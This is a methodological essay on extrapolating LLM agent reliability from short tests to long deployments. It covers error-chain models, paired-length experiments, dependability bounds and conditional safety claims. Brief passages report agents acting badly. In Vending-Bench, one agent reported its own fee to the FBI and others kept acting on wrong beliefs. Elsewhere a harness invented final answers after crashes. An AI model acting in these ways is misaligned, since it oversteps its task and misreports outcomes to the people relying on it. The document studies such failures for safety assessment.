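An analyst who measures q, r and b on 24-step tasks and uses them to predict survival over 48 steps relies on two assumptions. One is that the probabilities stay the same after step 24, which is stationarity. The other is that the agent gets through the first 24 steps of a 48-step task just as it gets through a 24-step task. This is the prefix assumption. If P(s | c) is the chance that a run is still free of failure after s steps of a task with c steps, the assumption is that

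P(s | c) = P(s | c′) for every s up to the shorter of the two lengths

Every extrapolation from short tests assumes that a short episode behaves like the start of a long one. Even a model whose hazard changes over time uses early hazards estimated from short tasks for the start of long ones.

The prefix assumption and stationarity can each fail without the other. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of final failure at every step of a 24-step task. In a 48-step task, agent A's chance is 2% at every step, while agent B's is 1% for the first 24 steps and 3% after that. Agent A's chance is constant within each task but depends on the task's length, so only the prefix assumption fails. For agent B, only stationarity fails, because its first 24 steps match the shorter task but its chance of failure then rises.

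| | Survives a 24-step task | Survives a 48-step task | Survives the first 24 steps of a 48-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from short tests | 79% | 62% | 79% |
| Agent A | 79% | 38% | 62% |
| Agent B | 79% | 38% | 79% |

### Why final results rarely reveal a violation

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent completed each task. This gives the first two columns of the table, which are the same for both agents. Zhao proves more generally that if lengthening a task never raises its success rate, a single survival curve can pass through the success rates at all lengths. A model in which every short task is the start of a longer one then fits the data perfectly, whatever happened in the early steps of the long tasks. A better estimator cannot distinguish this model from one in which short tasks differ from the start of long ones, because both produce the same data.

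*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a typical case, tested eight models on 120 tasks and measured task length by a reference solution. The success rate fell by 43.1 percentage points from the shortest to the longest tasks in a family. *InteractiveWorld* rightly adds that this drop does not prove that length causes failure.

A few patterns in final results do contradict the prefix assumption. The simplest is a higher success rate on longer tasks. Another needs repeated runs. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the other half, but solves every 48-step task half of the time. The average is 50% at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, extra steps can only lower a task's success rate, so an unchanged average would mean that no task's rate had changed, and the repeated runs show otherwise. (This assumes that the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike.)

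### Checkpoints and paired lengths

The last column of the table does separate the two agents. To measure it, the analyst records whether each run of the long task is still correct at a checkpoint and compares the results with runs of the short task. The analyst must choose the checkpoint before the test, because otherwise they could pick the step that happened to show the largest gap. The long and short tasks must also have the same content, correct answers and scoring on the steps they share.

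Using different tasks at each length is enough to compare averages, but it can miss effects that cancel out because some tasks become harder and others easier. In a paired test, the analyst runs each instance several times at both lengths, then subtracts the share of long runs that are correct at the checkpoint from the share of short runs. If length makes no difference, each instance's gap is as likely to be positive as negative, so the analyst can flip the signs of the gaps at random thousands of times and count how often the average gap is as large as the observed one. This needs no model of how difficulty varies between tasks, but all the runs must be independent.

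### Four experiments on chained arithmetic

Zhao ran the paired test on a task in which a model receives a starting value and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and computes

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for each k in turn. With a starting value of 3 and first coefficients of 2 and 1, the first answer is 7. All values stay between 0 and 9, and the 24-step task is exactly the first half of the 48-step one. Each experiment used 100 new instances with eight runs per length. Three of them tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The fourth tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It made no errors on the first 24 steps in a preliminary trial, so Zhao doubled the lengths to 48 and 96.

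In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, and 573 of 800 did when it had 48. The model did worse in the longer task on 65 instances, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The second experiment used two sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words.

| Experiment | Model and setting | Lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps | 95% interval |
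|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Second | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second | Qwen3-8B, recommended setting | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B, recommended setting | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b, recommended setting | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

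Zhao fixed the plans and code before each experiment but did not deposit them in an outside registry. In the third experiment, the paired gap was one component of the preregistered main comparison, not a separate test.

The constant-hazard assumption failed as well as the prefix assumption. In the first experiment, 87% of runs completed the 24-step task. If the hazard were constant on each instance, at least 76% would complete the 48-step task, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. About 72% of the 48-step runs were still correct at step 24, so most of the shortfall arose in the second half of the task.

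With Qwen3-8B at its recommended setting, task length did not affect the early steps. In the second experiment, the 24-step and 48-step tasks were level at step 6, 2.0 points apart at step 18 and 12.8 points apart at step 24. Among runs with no error by step 18, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19–24 in the 24-step task, compared with 13.4% in the 48-step task. The error rate per step was therefore about eight times as high in the longer task, a difference that a checkpoint at step 12 would probably have missed. Gpt-oss-20b failed more often in the longer task even before the end of the shared steps. On steps 25–30, its failure rate was 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step task.

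These violations also distort estimates of how the hazard changes during a task. In the second experiment, the Weibull shape was 7.5 when estimated from final results at different lengths, but 4.2 when the same estimator was applied within the 48-step runs. The estimator had overstated the shape in some earlier checks, but in 240 simulations where the prefix assumption held, the estimate from final results was clearly higher than the within-run estimate only once. The signs of a rising hazard in METR's data could be exaggerated in the same way.

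### Longer inputs and longer outputs

A 48-step task has longer lists in its prompt and asks for more answers. To separate these effects, Zhao added prompts that told the model to output only the first 24 values, some with lists of 24 coefficients and some with lists of 48. The fourth experiment did the same with 48 and 96. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each change.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, third experiment | gpt-oss-20b |
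|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More answers requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Added instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the total for both models, and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) to the prompt, but the model also wrote 42% more. The cause could therefore be either the difficulty of finding the right coefficient or the longer reasoning.

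The drop in success from requesting more answers is less certain, partly because that comparison also removes the added instruction. For Qwen3-8B, the drop was 3.7 points in the second experiment and indistinguishable from zero in the third. For gpt-oss-20b, 69 of the 800 runs at length 96 gave no readable answer and counted as failures. If all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the total gap would still be at least 22.8 points, but the part due to requesting more answers could be as small as 2.7 points.

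The effect can appear even when steps do not depend on each other. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate expressions that needed no lists, doubling the number of expressions lowered accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points (interval 1.5 to 6.1).

### Posing the second half as a new task

In the third experiment, Zhao also set steps 25–48 as a new 24-step task that started from the correct value at step 24. In each block of six steps, between 1.4% and 4.6% of the runs that were still correct went wrong. This is about the same as in the first 24 steps of an ordinary short task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's reasoning about steps 1–24, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. In the chain, a run that is correct at step 24 and a new run from the same value are both "clean", but their error rates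 differ.

Splitting a task also helped in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which had models multiply long strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, position by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole answer right half of the time on strings of about 80 positions. Splitting the string between two prompts raised that length to 136, and using three raised it to 155. If errors were independent and equally likely at every position, splitting would make no difference, because the number of positions stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it combined correct pieces into a wrong answer in 18% of cases with two pieces and 24% with three.

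Zhao's results come from two open models doing one kind of arithmetic, with no tools or environment. A run counted as failed at its first wrong value, whatever the model did afterwards, so the results contain no recovery transitions. They give evidence about q, but not about whether r or b depends on the length of a task.

### Other studies that vary length

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar effect in a much stronger model. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points compared with rerunning the questions one at a time. Questions that needed little reasoning showed no such loss.

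Li and colleagues attribute the losses to models spending less reasoning on each question. By the typical trend across their open models, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. This cannot fully explain the result for Zhao's chain, where Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer task (195 tokens against 144) and still did worse. Li and colleagues also found that a given model tended to fail on the same questions at every group size, but that different models failed on different questions, so a prefix test on one model may be weak evidence about another.

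*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports the opposite result. The average accuracy of two reasoning models across 13 benchmarks rose from 75.0% with one question per prompt to 78.2% with 15. The paper attributes the gain to shared prompts keeping models from overthinking. Li and colleagues' main test could hardly have found such a gain, because it used only questions the models already answered correctly. But when they used all the science questions in groups of six, accuracy still fell, by 10.5 points on average and by 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. Sharing a prompt probably affects models differently, and it may help some.

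The studies also disagree about whether the amount of text or the number of steps reduces performance more. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave models many items to process at once. Accuracy fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that, and the number of items had a larger effect than the length of the text. Mittal kept the number of steps fixed and shortened the record of earlier turns, which made success fall faster with length. This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding about longer lists, but Mittal removed the agent's own working, which it may have needed, while Zhao added coefficients that the shared steps did not use.

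Extra text can also impair one part of a task without clearly affecting another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps, adding two numbers and updating a counter at each step. The counter never failed in 20 ordinary runs. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but there was no clear change in how often the model processed the current entry correctly. A checkpoint that tested only the sums would not have detected the counter failures.

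### How to run the test on agents

Evidence about agents is only suggestive so far, because the long and short tasks differ in more than length. The same limitation applies to Khanal and colleagues' finding that early failures are more common in very long episodes.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether recovery depends on task length. It tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of five sizes, with automatic checks on each local goal. After failing a check, agents passed it within seven more attempts in 87.9% of cases on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. Agents also gave up sooner on large tasks. Among failed runs that ended with a submitted answer, the share with under a quarter of the goals met and over half of the tool calls unused rose from 2.4% to 54.0%. If both patterns held for short and long versions of the same task,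 short tests would overestimate r and underestimate b. But the larger tasks had different goals with more connections between them, which may have made each goal harder to repair.

Comparing subtasks with whole tasks can mislead as well. In *LabOSBench*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated laboratory instruments. GPT-5.5 scored 72.6% on single subtasks but completed only 26.3% of full workflows. They interpreted this gap as severe error accumulation. But if the subtasks were independent and as hard in a workflow as alone, the subtask scores would imply a completion rate of at most 19%. On the X-ray diffraction instrument, GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5% on eight separate subtasks and completed all eight in 60% of full runs. These figures are rough, with only two runs per subtask and ten per workflow, but they suggest some subtasks were easier as part of a workflow.

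A proper test could take a task with a checkable result, such as cleaning a data file, and build a longer task in which the agent must then analyse that file. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a benchmark that already lengthens baseline tasks in a controlled way, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has automatic subtask graders that could serve as checkpoints. The checkpoint should be the finished file and not a step number, because agents choose their own routes and step 24 of one run may have nothing in common with step 24 of another. Four versions would cover the comparisons in Zhao's experiments:

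- cleaning the file, with nothing else in the instructions or folder
- cleaning the file and then analysing it
- cleaning the file only, with all the material for the analysis also present
- analysing a verified clean file, in a new episode

The last version requires setting the environment to a known correct state, as LabOSBench's simulators can do before each subtask.

Labellers would mark errors and recoveries up to the checkpoint, ideally without knowing which version a run came from, and the analyst would compare q, r and b between versions. An error still open at the checkpoint becomes a final failure in the short version, because the episode ends there, but the agent can still repair it in the long version. Counting it as a failure only in the short version would artificially raise the estimate of b for short tasks, so the analyst should treat it as censored in both. Agents may also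 review their work just before they submit it, which in the long version happens after the checkpoint, so the analyst should check the cleaned file again at the end of the long run.

With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, eight runs of 24 steps on each of 100 tasks would contain about 500 errors per version. That is enough to detect a fall in r from 0.25 to 0.20, unless the errors cluster on a few tasks. A benchmark that cannot run each task at two lengths could use different tasks for each length. Zhao simulated this by assigning half of the instances to each length. The test detected the violation in all 200 random splits of the second experiment and in 76% of those of the third.

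## When short tests justify claims about long deployments

An analyst can estimate survival over a long deployment by multiplying the pass rate from short tests by itself, or by fitting a chain to the step labels and calculating survival from it. Multiplying is simpler but usually too optimistic. The chain gives the right answer if seven premises hold.

### Extending a ten-step pass rate

Take an agent with q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery, and a ten-step test that the agent passes if it has not finally failed by the end. With r = 0, survival from a clean start is

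S(n) = 2.5 × 0.97^n − 1.5 × 0.95^n

which is 94.5% at step 10. If 100 steps were simply ten such tests in a row, 0.945^10, or 57%, of agents would survive them. The formula gives 11%.

The gap arises because the agent starts every test in a clean state. Of the agents that survive ten steps, 22% carry an error into step 11, but multiplying the pass rates treats them as clean. The 57% figure would be correct if someone reset the agent to a clean state after every tenth step.

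Recovery narrows the gap between predicted and true survival. With r = 0.25, 96.8% of agents survive the test and only 9% of the survivors are in error. Repeatedly multiplying the test survival rate gives a prediction of 72% survival at 100 steps, but the true figure is 64%. At 1,000 steps the prediction is 4% and the true figure is 1%, because the small overestimate compounds a hundred times.

In both examples, a clean agent is more likely to survive than one in error, so multiplying the tests' survival rates gives an upper bound on survival in a long deployment. Multiplying the share of tests that end clean gives a lower bound, because it leaves out agents that are in error at a ten-step mark but still survive. For 100 steps, the lower and upper bounds are 5% and 57% without recovery, and 28% and 72% with r = 0.25.

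A chain fitted to the step labels avoids the problem, because it uses the number of agents in error and what happened to them next. With enough ten-step tests it would give the correct 11% and 64%, provided that:

1. The labels capture what matters for the outcome.
2. The next state depends only on the current one.
3. The transition probabilities are constant.
4. Long episodes begin like short ones.
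5. Deployment has the same mix of tasks and the same conditions as the tests.
6. The tests have visited every route to failure.
7. The estimates are precise enough for the length in question.

### Labels, memory and constant probabilities

Labellers can miss an agent's false belief and mark a run as clean when it is already in error. Confusing these two states sometimes has little effect on the estimates. In the earlier example, expected life was still 220 steps when 1% of clean steps were wrongly labelled as errors. Missing final failures is worse, because counting one in five of them as survival would make the estimated hazard nearly a fifth too low. To look for missed failures, the analyst can audit a random sample of surviving runs against records that the agent did not write, such as a payment service's log. Even if an audit of 100 surviving runs finds no failures, up to 3% of surviving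 runs could still contain hidden ones, which is about the rate of visible failure in the ten-step tests with r = 0.25.

Memorylessness is harder to defend, because an agent's context usually holds its past errors, and in several experiments these affected later steps. But violating this assumption does not always change the result. SafetyDrift's chain failed a test of memorylessness and still predicted violations as well as a second-order chain did. So besides testing the chain's order, the analyst should recalculate the claimed survival with a richer model, such as one in which recovery depends on how long the error has lasted, and check whether the figure changes.

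A safety case can also replace the second and third premises with a weaker one. The probabilities may vary with time and history, provided that at every step the chance of a new error is at most q, the chance that an error becomes final is at most b, and the chance of recovery is at least r. If q + r is no more than 1, the chance of survival is then at least as high as in the chain with exactly those values. In that chain, a clean agent's prospects are never worse than those of an agent in error, so fewer errors, fewer final failures or more recoveries cannot lower the chance of survival.

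The weaker premise supports only a weaker claim about survival. With q, b and r at the unfavourable ends of their earlier 95% intervals (0.036, 0.076 and 0.21), the guaranteed survival at 100 steps is 43%, compared with an estimate of 64%. Those intervals are also for averages, whereas the guarantee needs limits that hold in the worst circumstances. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard errors, the average recovery probability was 0.18, but for hard errors it was 0.02. An analyst who relies on limits has to look for the steps most likely to break them, such as steps late in a long run or in errors that have already lasted a long time.

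If the probabilities drift, perhaps because the agent's stored notes go out of date, the analyst should see a difference between early and late steps in repeated runs of the same task. Comparing steps from different tasks is not enough, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can look like drift.

The evidence against the prefix assumption is more direct, since accuracy on the shared first steps fell in all four of Zhao's main experiments when the task was longer. Those tasks put all of the later work into the prompt, and an agent that receives its work piece by piece may not show the same drop. Running the same task at two lengths and comparing the results at a shared checkpoint would show whether a particular agent does.

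### Conditions and routes that the tests missed

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) examines how far testing can support claims about safety-critical programs. They point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody then knew how to measure the stress of an environment well enough to calculate reliability at one site from reliability at the other.

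Part of the difference between tests and deployment is the mix of tasks, and an analyst who has fitted each type of task separately can reweight the results. Other differences need new tests. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks with injected tool faults, environment changes such as renamed parameters or reordered fields, and reworded instructions. They divide the success rate under each change by the ordinary success rate. On short tasks, this ratio can understate the effect a change would have on long ones. If success on ten-step tasks falls from 94.5% to 89%, the ratio is 0.94, but the average hazard has roughly doubled. Even by the optimistic method of multiplying pass rates, survival at 100 steps falls from 57% to 31%.

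Operators can also check the claim by monitoring the agent after deployment. Errors are more useful for this than final failures because they are more common. With q = 0.03, an operator should see about 30 errors in 1,000 clean steps. If q has doubled, there will be about 60, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same period there might be only four or five final failures, too few to reveal a change.

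The premise about routes to failure is probably the hardest to support. Littlewood and Strigini object that a Markov model of a program typically includes only the transitions its designer planned, so it does not account for control-flow upsets or gaps in the specification. A chain estimated from logs does not depend on a designer's plan, but it contains only transitions that occurred in the tests or that the analyst thought to add.

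For example, the usual labels for failure type and responsible agent did not represent the content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found. In 25 runs, the harness invented a final answer after such a crash. Human annotators had blamed 21 of these runs on an agent other than the orchestrator, the coordinating agent that had crashed. Wang and colleagues therefore counted the crashes by scanning the raw text of the logs.

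If no failure by a new route occurs in 4,400 test steps, the combined hazard of all such routes is at most about 0.07% per step, with 95% confidence. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of such a failure could still be as high as 49%. Smoothing does not solve this, because the added counts determine the estimate for unseen routes. A better guide is the number of failure routes that the tests visited exactly once. If 6 of 20 failures came by such routes, about 30% of future failures will come by routes not yet seen, according to a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

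Both calculations assume that the unseen routes were open during the tests. If a route opens only after 5,000 steps, when a disk fills up or a password expires, no number of 100-step tests will reveal it. The analyst has to think of such routes and create the conditions that open them.

### How errors grow with length

The precision of the hazard estimate matters more as the deployment gets longer. If the hazard h is small and constant, the probability of surviving n steps is about e^(−hn), where hn is the expected number of failures over n steps if a new agent replaces each one that fails. The table shows how a 20% error in the hazard affects the survival probability.

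| Expected failures | Survival | Hazard 20% higher | Hazard 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

The absolute error in predicted survival is largest near one expected failure, but the ratio between true and predicted survival keeps growing as the run gets longer. With a hazard of 0.46% per step, the agent reaches one expected failure at about 217 steps and five at about 1,085. To predict survival to within a factor of 1.5 at five expected failures, the analyst must know the hazard to within 8%.

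Most safety cases concern the top of the table or beyond. If the expected number of failures is 0.01, a 20% error in the hazard changes the chance of failure only from 1.0% to 1.2%. These cases are difficult because the tests may contain no failures.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a test without failures is worth. They treat the unknown failure rate as a random quantity whose distribution, before the test, has two parameters, here called α and β. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

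((β + t₀) / (β + t₀ + t))^α

If an observer starts with no useful knowledge (α = 1 and β = 0), the probability that a program will run for a further time t without failing, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. If time is counted in steps, a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 steps requires 99,000 steps without a failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

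The exact figures depend on the starting belief. With α = 1/2, another common choice, the even chance becomes 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about the starting belief, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. If an observer starts with strong confidence in the program, most of the final confidence comes from that starting belief. In their example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

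They also note that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure can rule this out. A new version of an agent's model or harness can likewise introduce faults that tests of earlier versions cannot rule out.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. If the rate changes during an episode, many short tests are not equivalent to one long run with the same total number of steps. In the ten-step tests without recovery, the failure rate averages 0.56% per step, while the long-run rate is 3%.

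A chain can reduce the amount of testing because the hazard can be calculated from events more common than failure. Consider a much better agent, with q = 0.001, r = 0.5 and b = 0.001. Its expected life is about 500,000 steps, so observing 20 failures directly would take about ten million steps. Alternatively, the analyst could run about 10,000 tests that start from planted errors and last two steps each, which would yield 20 failures. Another 20,000 ordinary steps would yield 20 natural errors. This takes about 40,000 steps in total, but the relative error of the hazard estimate is 32% instead of 22%.

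Littlewood and Strigini call this structural modelling and caution that the model's structure has to be right. Here, the planted errors must be as hard to repair as natural ones, and the agent must enter the error state before it can fail. The chain reduces the testing time needed by assuming both conditions, so conclusions from a short test are only as reliable as the evidence for those assumptions.

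*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) adds that cheaper computing has since made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether the test oracle (the procedure that decides whether a test passed) is completely trustworthy. For agents, the oracle is often another language model, so this doubt is at least as serious.

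### Validation on held-out lengths

The most direct way to test all the premises together is to predict the results of longer episodes before running them. For example, the analyst fits the chain to episodes of up to 50 steps, predicts survival at 100 and 200 steps, and then compares the predictions with new episodes of those lengths. A chain fitted to complete episodes automatically matches their overall success rate, but it may not match survival in episodes longer than those it was fitted to.

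*Measuring the Unmeasurable* opens with a hypothetical company whose refund agent succeeds in 72% of benchmark tasks. The company wants to know how reliable the agent would be with a larger step budget. TraceToChain's own test used runs held out from fitting but did not hold out any run lengths, so the company would still have to run its agent with the larger budget to check TraceToChain's prediction.

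The check works well at a length where about one failure per run is expected, because rival predictions differ most there. For the agent with r = 0.25, the chain predicts 64% survival at 100 steps, and multiplying ten-step pass rates predicts 72%. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 points, which may be too large to distinguish the two predictions. At 220 steps, the predictions are 37% and 49%, and 100 runs are usually enough to distinguish them. For a highly reliable agent, runs long enough to expect one failure may be impractical, and the check then has much less power.

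A constant-hazard model that passes a check at one length can still fail at a longer one. In Mittal's hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of two or four hops, but its success rate fell to 87% at eight hops and 13% at sixteen. With about 15 runs at each length, the perfect score at four hops is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Under a constant hazard, that implies a success rate of at least 67% at eight hops and 45% at sixteen. A model fitted at four hops would therefore have passed a check at eight, where the observed rate was 87%, but failed at sixteen, where it was 13%.

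Tests on held-out episode lengths support claims only up to the longest length tested. Two agents can behave identically for 200 steps and differently afterwards, and no 200-step test can distinguish them. To make claims about longer episodes, an analyst needs a reason to think that nothing relevant changes after step 200. A reasonable precaution is to list the changes that will occur, such as the context window filling up or the harness summarising old messages for the first time, and to run the longest tests well past them.

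### A million steps without an error

Some designs make the premises much easier to defend. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal was a run with no wrong moves, so an accepted error counted as final.

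For each move, the system made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed the winning answer to the calls for the next move. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

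If each answer is right with probability p, above one half, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The error rate for short answers was around one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, a lead of two votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and the run succeeds 35% of the time. A lead of three leaves about one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the true error rate were three times as high, the run would still succeed 97% of the time with a lead of three. That lead keeps the expected number of failures per run far below one, so misestimating the error rate has little effect on the chance of success.

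Meyerson and colleagues used error rates measured on a random sample of steps to choose the model and the lead. The full run then finished without an error. This is the clearest case so far of a short test correctly predicting a very long run, and the design explains why. The model receives only the position and the previous move from the run, and these determine the right answer, so earlier errors cannot affect it through the context. The prompt has the same form throughout the run. The error rate also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, and the sampled steps came from the task itself.

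The premise about unseen routes came closest to failing. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggested that errors occurred at random. In the full run, when they kept long answers and repaired bad formatting, far more steps began with two wrong votes than chance would explain. One step, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. A sample of 10,000 steps out of a million has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one at even one step, voting would probably have chosen it and ended the run.

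Engineers met the same problem when they had several teams independently write the same program and compared the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The puzzle is also much simpler than most agents' work. Its state fits in a short prompt, only the agent's moves change that state, and the researchers supplied the strategy. *LEAD* (2026) isolates steps in the same way for the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, another puzzle with an equally compact state. An agent maintaining a codebase cannot write down everything relevant in a few lines, and whatever it leaves out becomes a new source of error.

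### Checkpoints and bounded episodes

A less drastic design lets the agent keep its context for a while and then checks the work. Suppose a verifier checks after every ten steps, finds any error and restores a clean state. The agent without recovery then survives 100 steps 57% of the time, the same figure that multiplying the pass rates gave, instead of 11%. If the verifier misses one error in ten at random, survival is 53%.

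Real verifiers probably miss the same kinds of error every time, so a false belief that passes one check may pass them all. Restoring the agent's own state does not reverse a payment it has already made. It also doesn't help if the plan is faulty, because the restored agent would follow the same plan again. A checkpoint helps most when it tests the result against something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a test suite.

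Bounded episodes have a similar effect. An operator who gives the agent 100 separate ten-step tasks, each with a new context and a verified starting point, needs only a claim about ten-step episodes. If failures are independent, the probability that all 100 tasks succeed is the product of their success rates. The episodes are not separate if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next or leaves files that a later task reads, because an error in one episode can then become the starting state of another.

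### Persistent memory and changing surroundings

Running a business has few of these protections. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on managing a simulated vending machine. They started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings. Each agent saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could store unlimited notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

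Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. All the models had runs that went wrong, usually in the same way. The supplier confirmed a delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When restocking failed, the agent tried to fix the problem instead of waiting a few hours for the delivery. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, discovered that it was still being charged the daily fee, and reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

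These agents were in the chain's error state, and r was low because each response took them further from the cause. They occasionally recovered. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that the business had failed, worked out more than 800 messages later that the goods had arrived, and made some sales. An estimate of r from the first 50 steps of such errors would have missed this recovery.

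Short tests would have revealed only some of these failures. The mistake about deliveries can occur with the first order, so a test lasting two or three simulated weeks could include it. Partway through its worst run, o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. A test that stopped after 500 messages would have missed this failure.

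A full context does not explain the decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after its context filled, and the correlation between the two dates across nine models was only 0.17. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000. Neither finding is strong, because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely.

These models are now old, and their failure rates do not describe current agents. Vending-Bench is still a good example of a deployment in which history and surroundings keep changing. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026). *AutoVend*, one of several newer benchmarks of this kind, also measures how performance changes over time, which is more useful for testing stationarity than a final bank balance.

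### Stating the result as a conditional claim

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims, on the grounds that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the agent with q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, estimated from 4,400 labelled steps, such a claim could read:

> If the listed premises hold, at least 50% of episodes survive 100 steps, with 97.5% confidence. The claim covers the model and harness versions, mix of task types, tools and permissions used in the tests. Every episode starts with an empty context, and the harness stops it at step 100.

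Nobody would deploy an agent this unreliable in a critical role, but a claim about a more reliable agent would have the same form. Enforcing the step limit in the harness keeps the deployment within the range that held-out tests can cover. The claim's premises should be listed after it, each with the check that supports it and the result of that check.

The same data support different claims at different levels of confidence. For this agent, they support a survival probability of at least 50% with 97.5% confidence, and at least 64% with about 50% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that testing has no universal limit, because the claim it can support, and the confidence in that claim, depend on the system and the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, also argue for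 treating confidence formally, because engineers can rarely be certain of such claims.

The 97.5% confidence covers only sampling error. The assessor must also judge how likely the premises are to hold, and the chance that all of them hold falls quickly as their number grows. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven premises and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 70%. Without independence, it could be anywhere between 65% and 95%. A regulator who reads "97.5%" without the condition that the premises hold would greatly overestimate what the tests have established.

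A record of successful predictions can raise that confidence, but slowly. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and an observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's chain has correctly predicted the held-out long runs of eight successive versions, the formula gives a 90% chance that it will do so for the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

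The safety case should also specify which events would require withdrawing the claim, such as a failure by a route missing from the chain, an error rate above the upper end of its interval, a change of model or tools, or a new type of task. After any of these, the operator can return to shorter episodes or closer supervision until new tests support a new claim.
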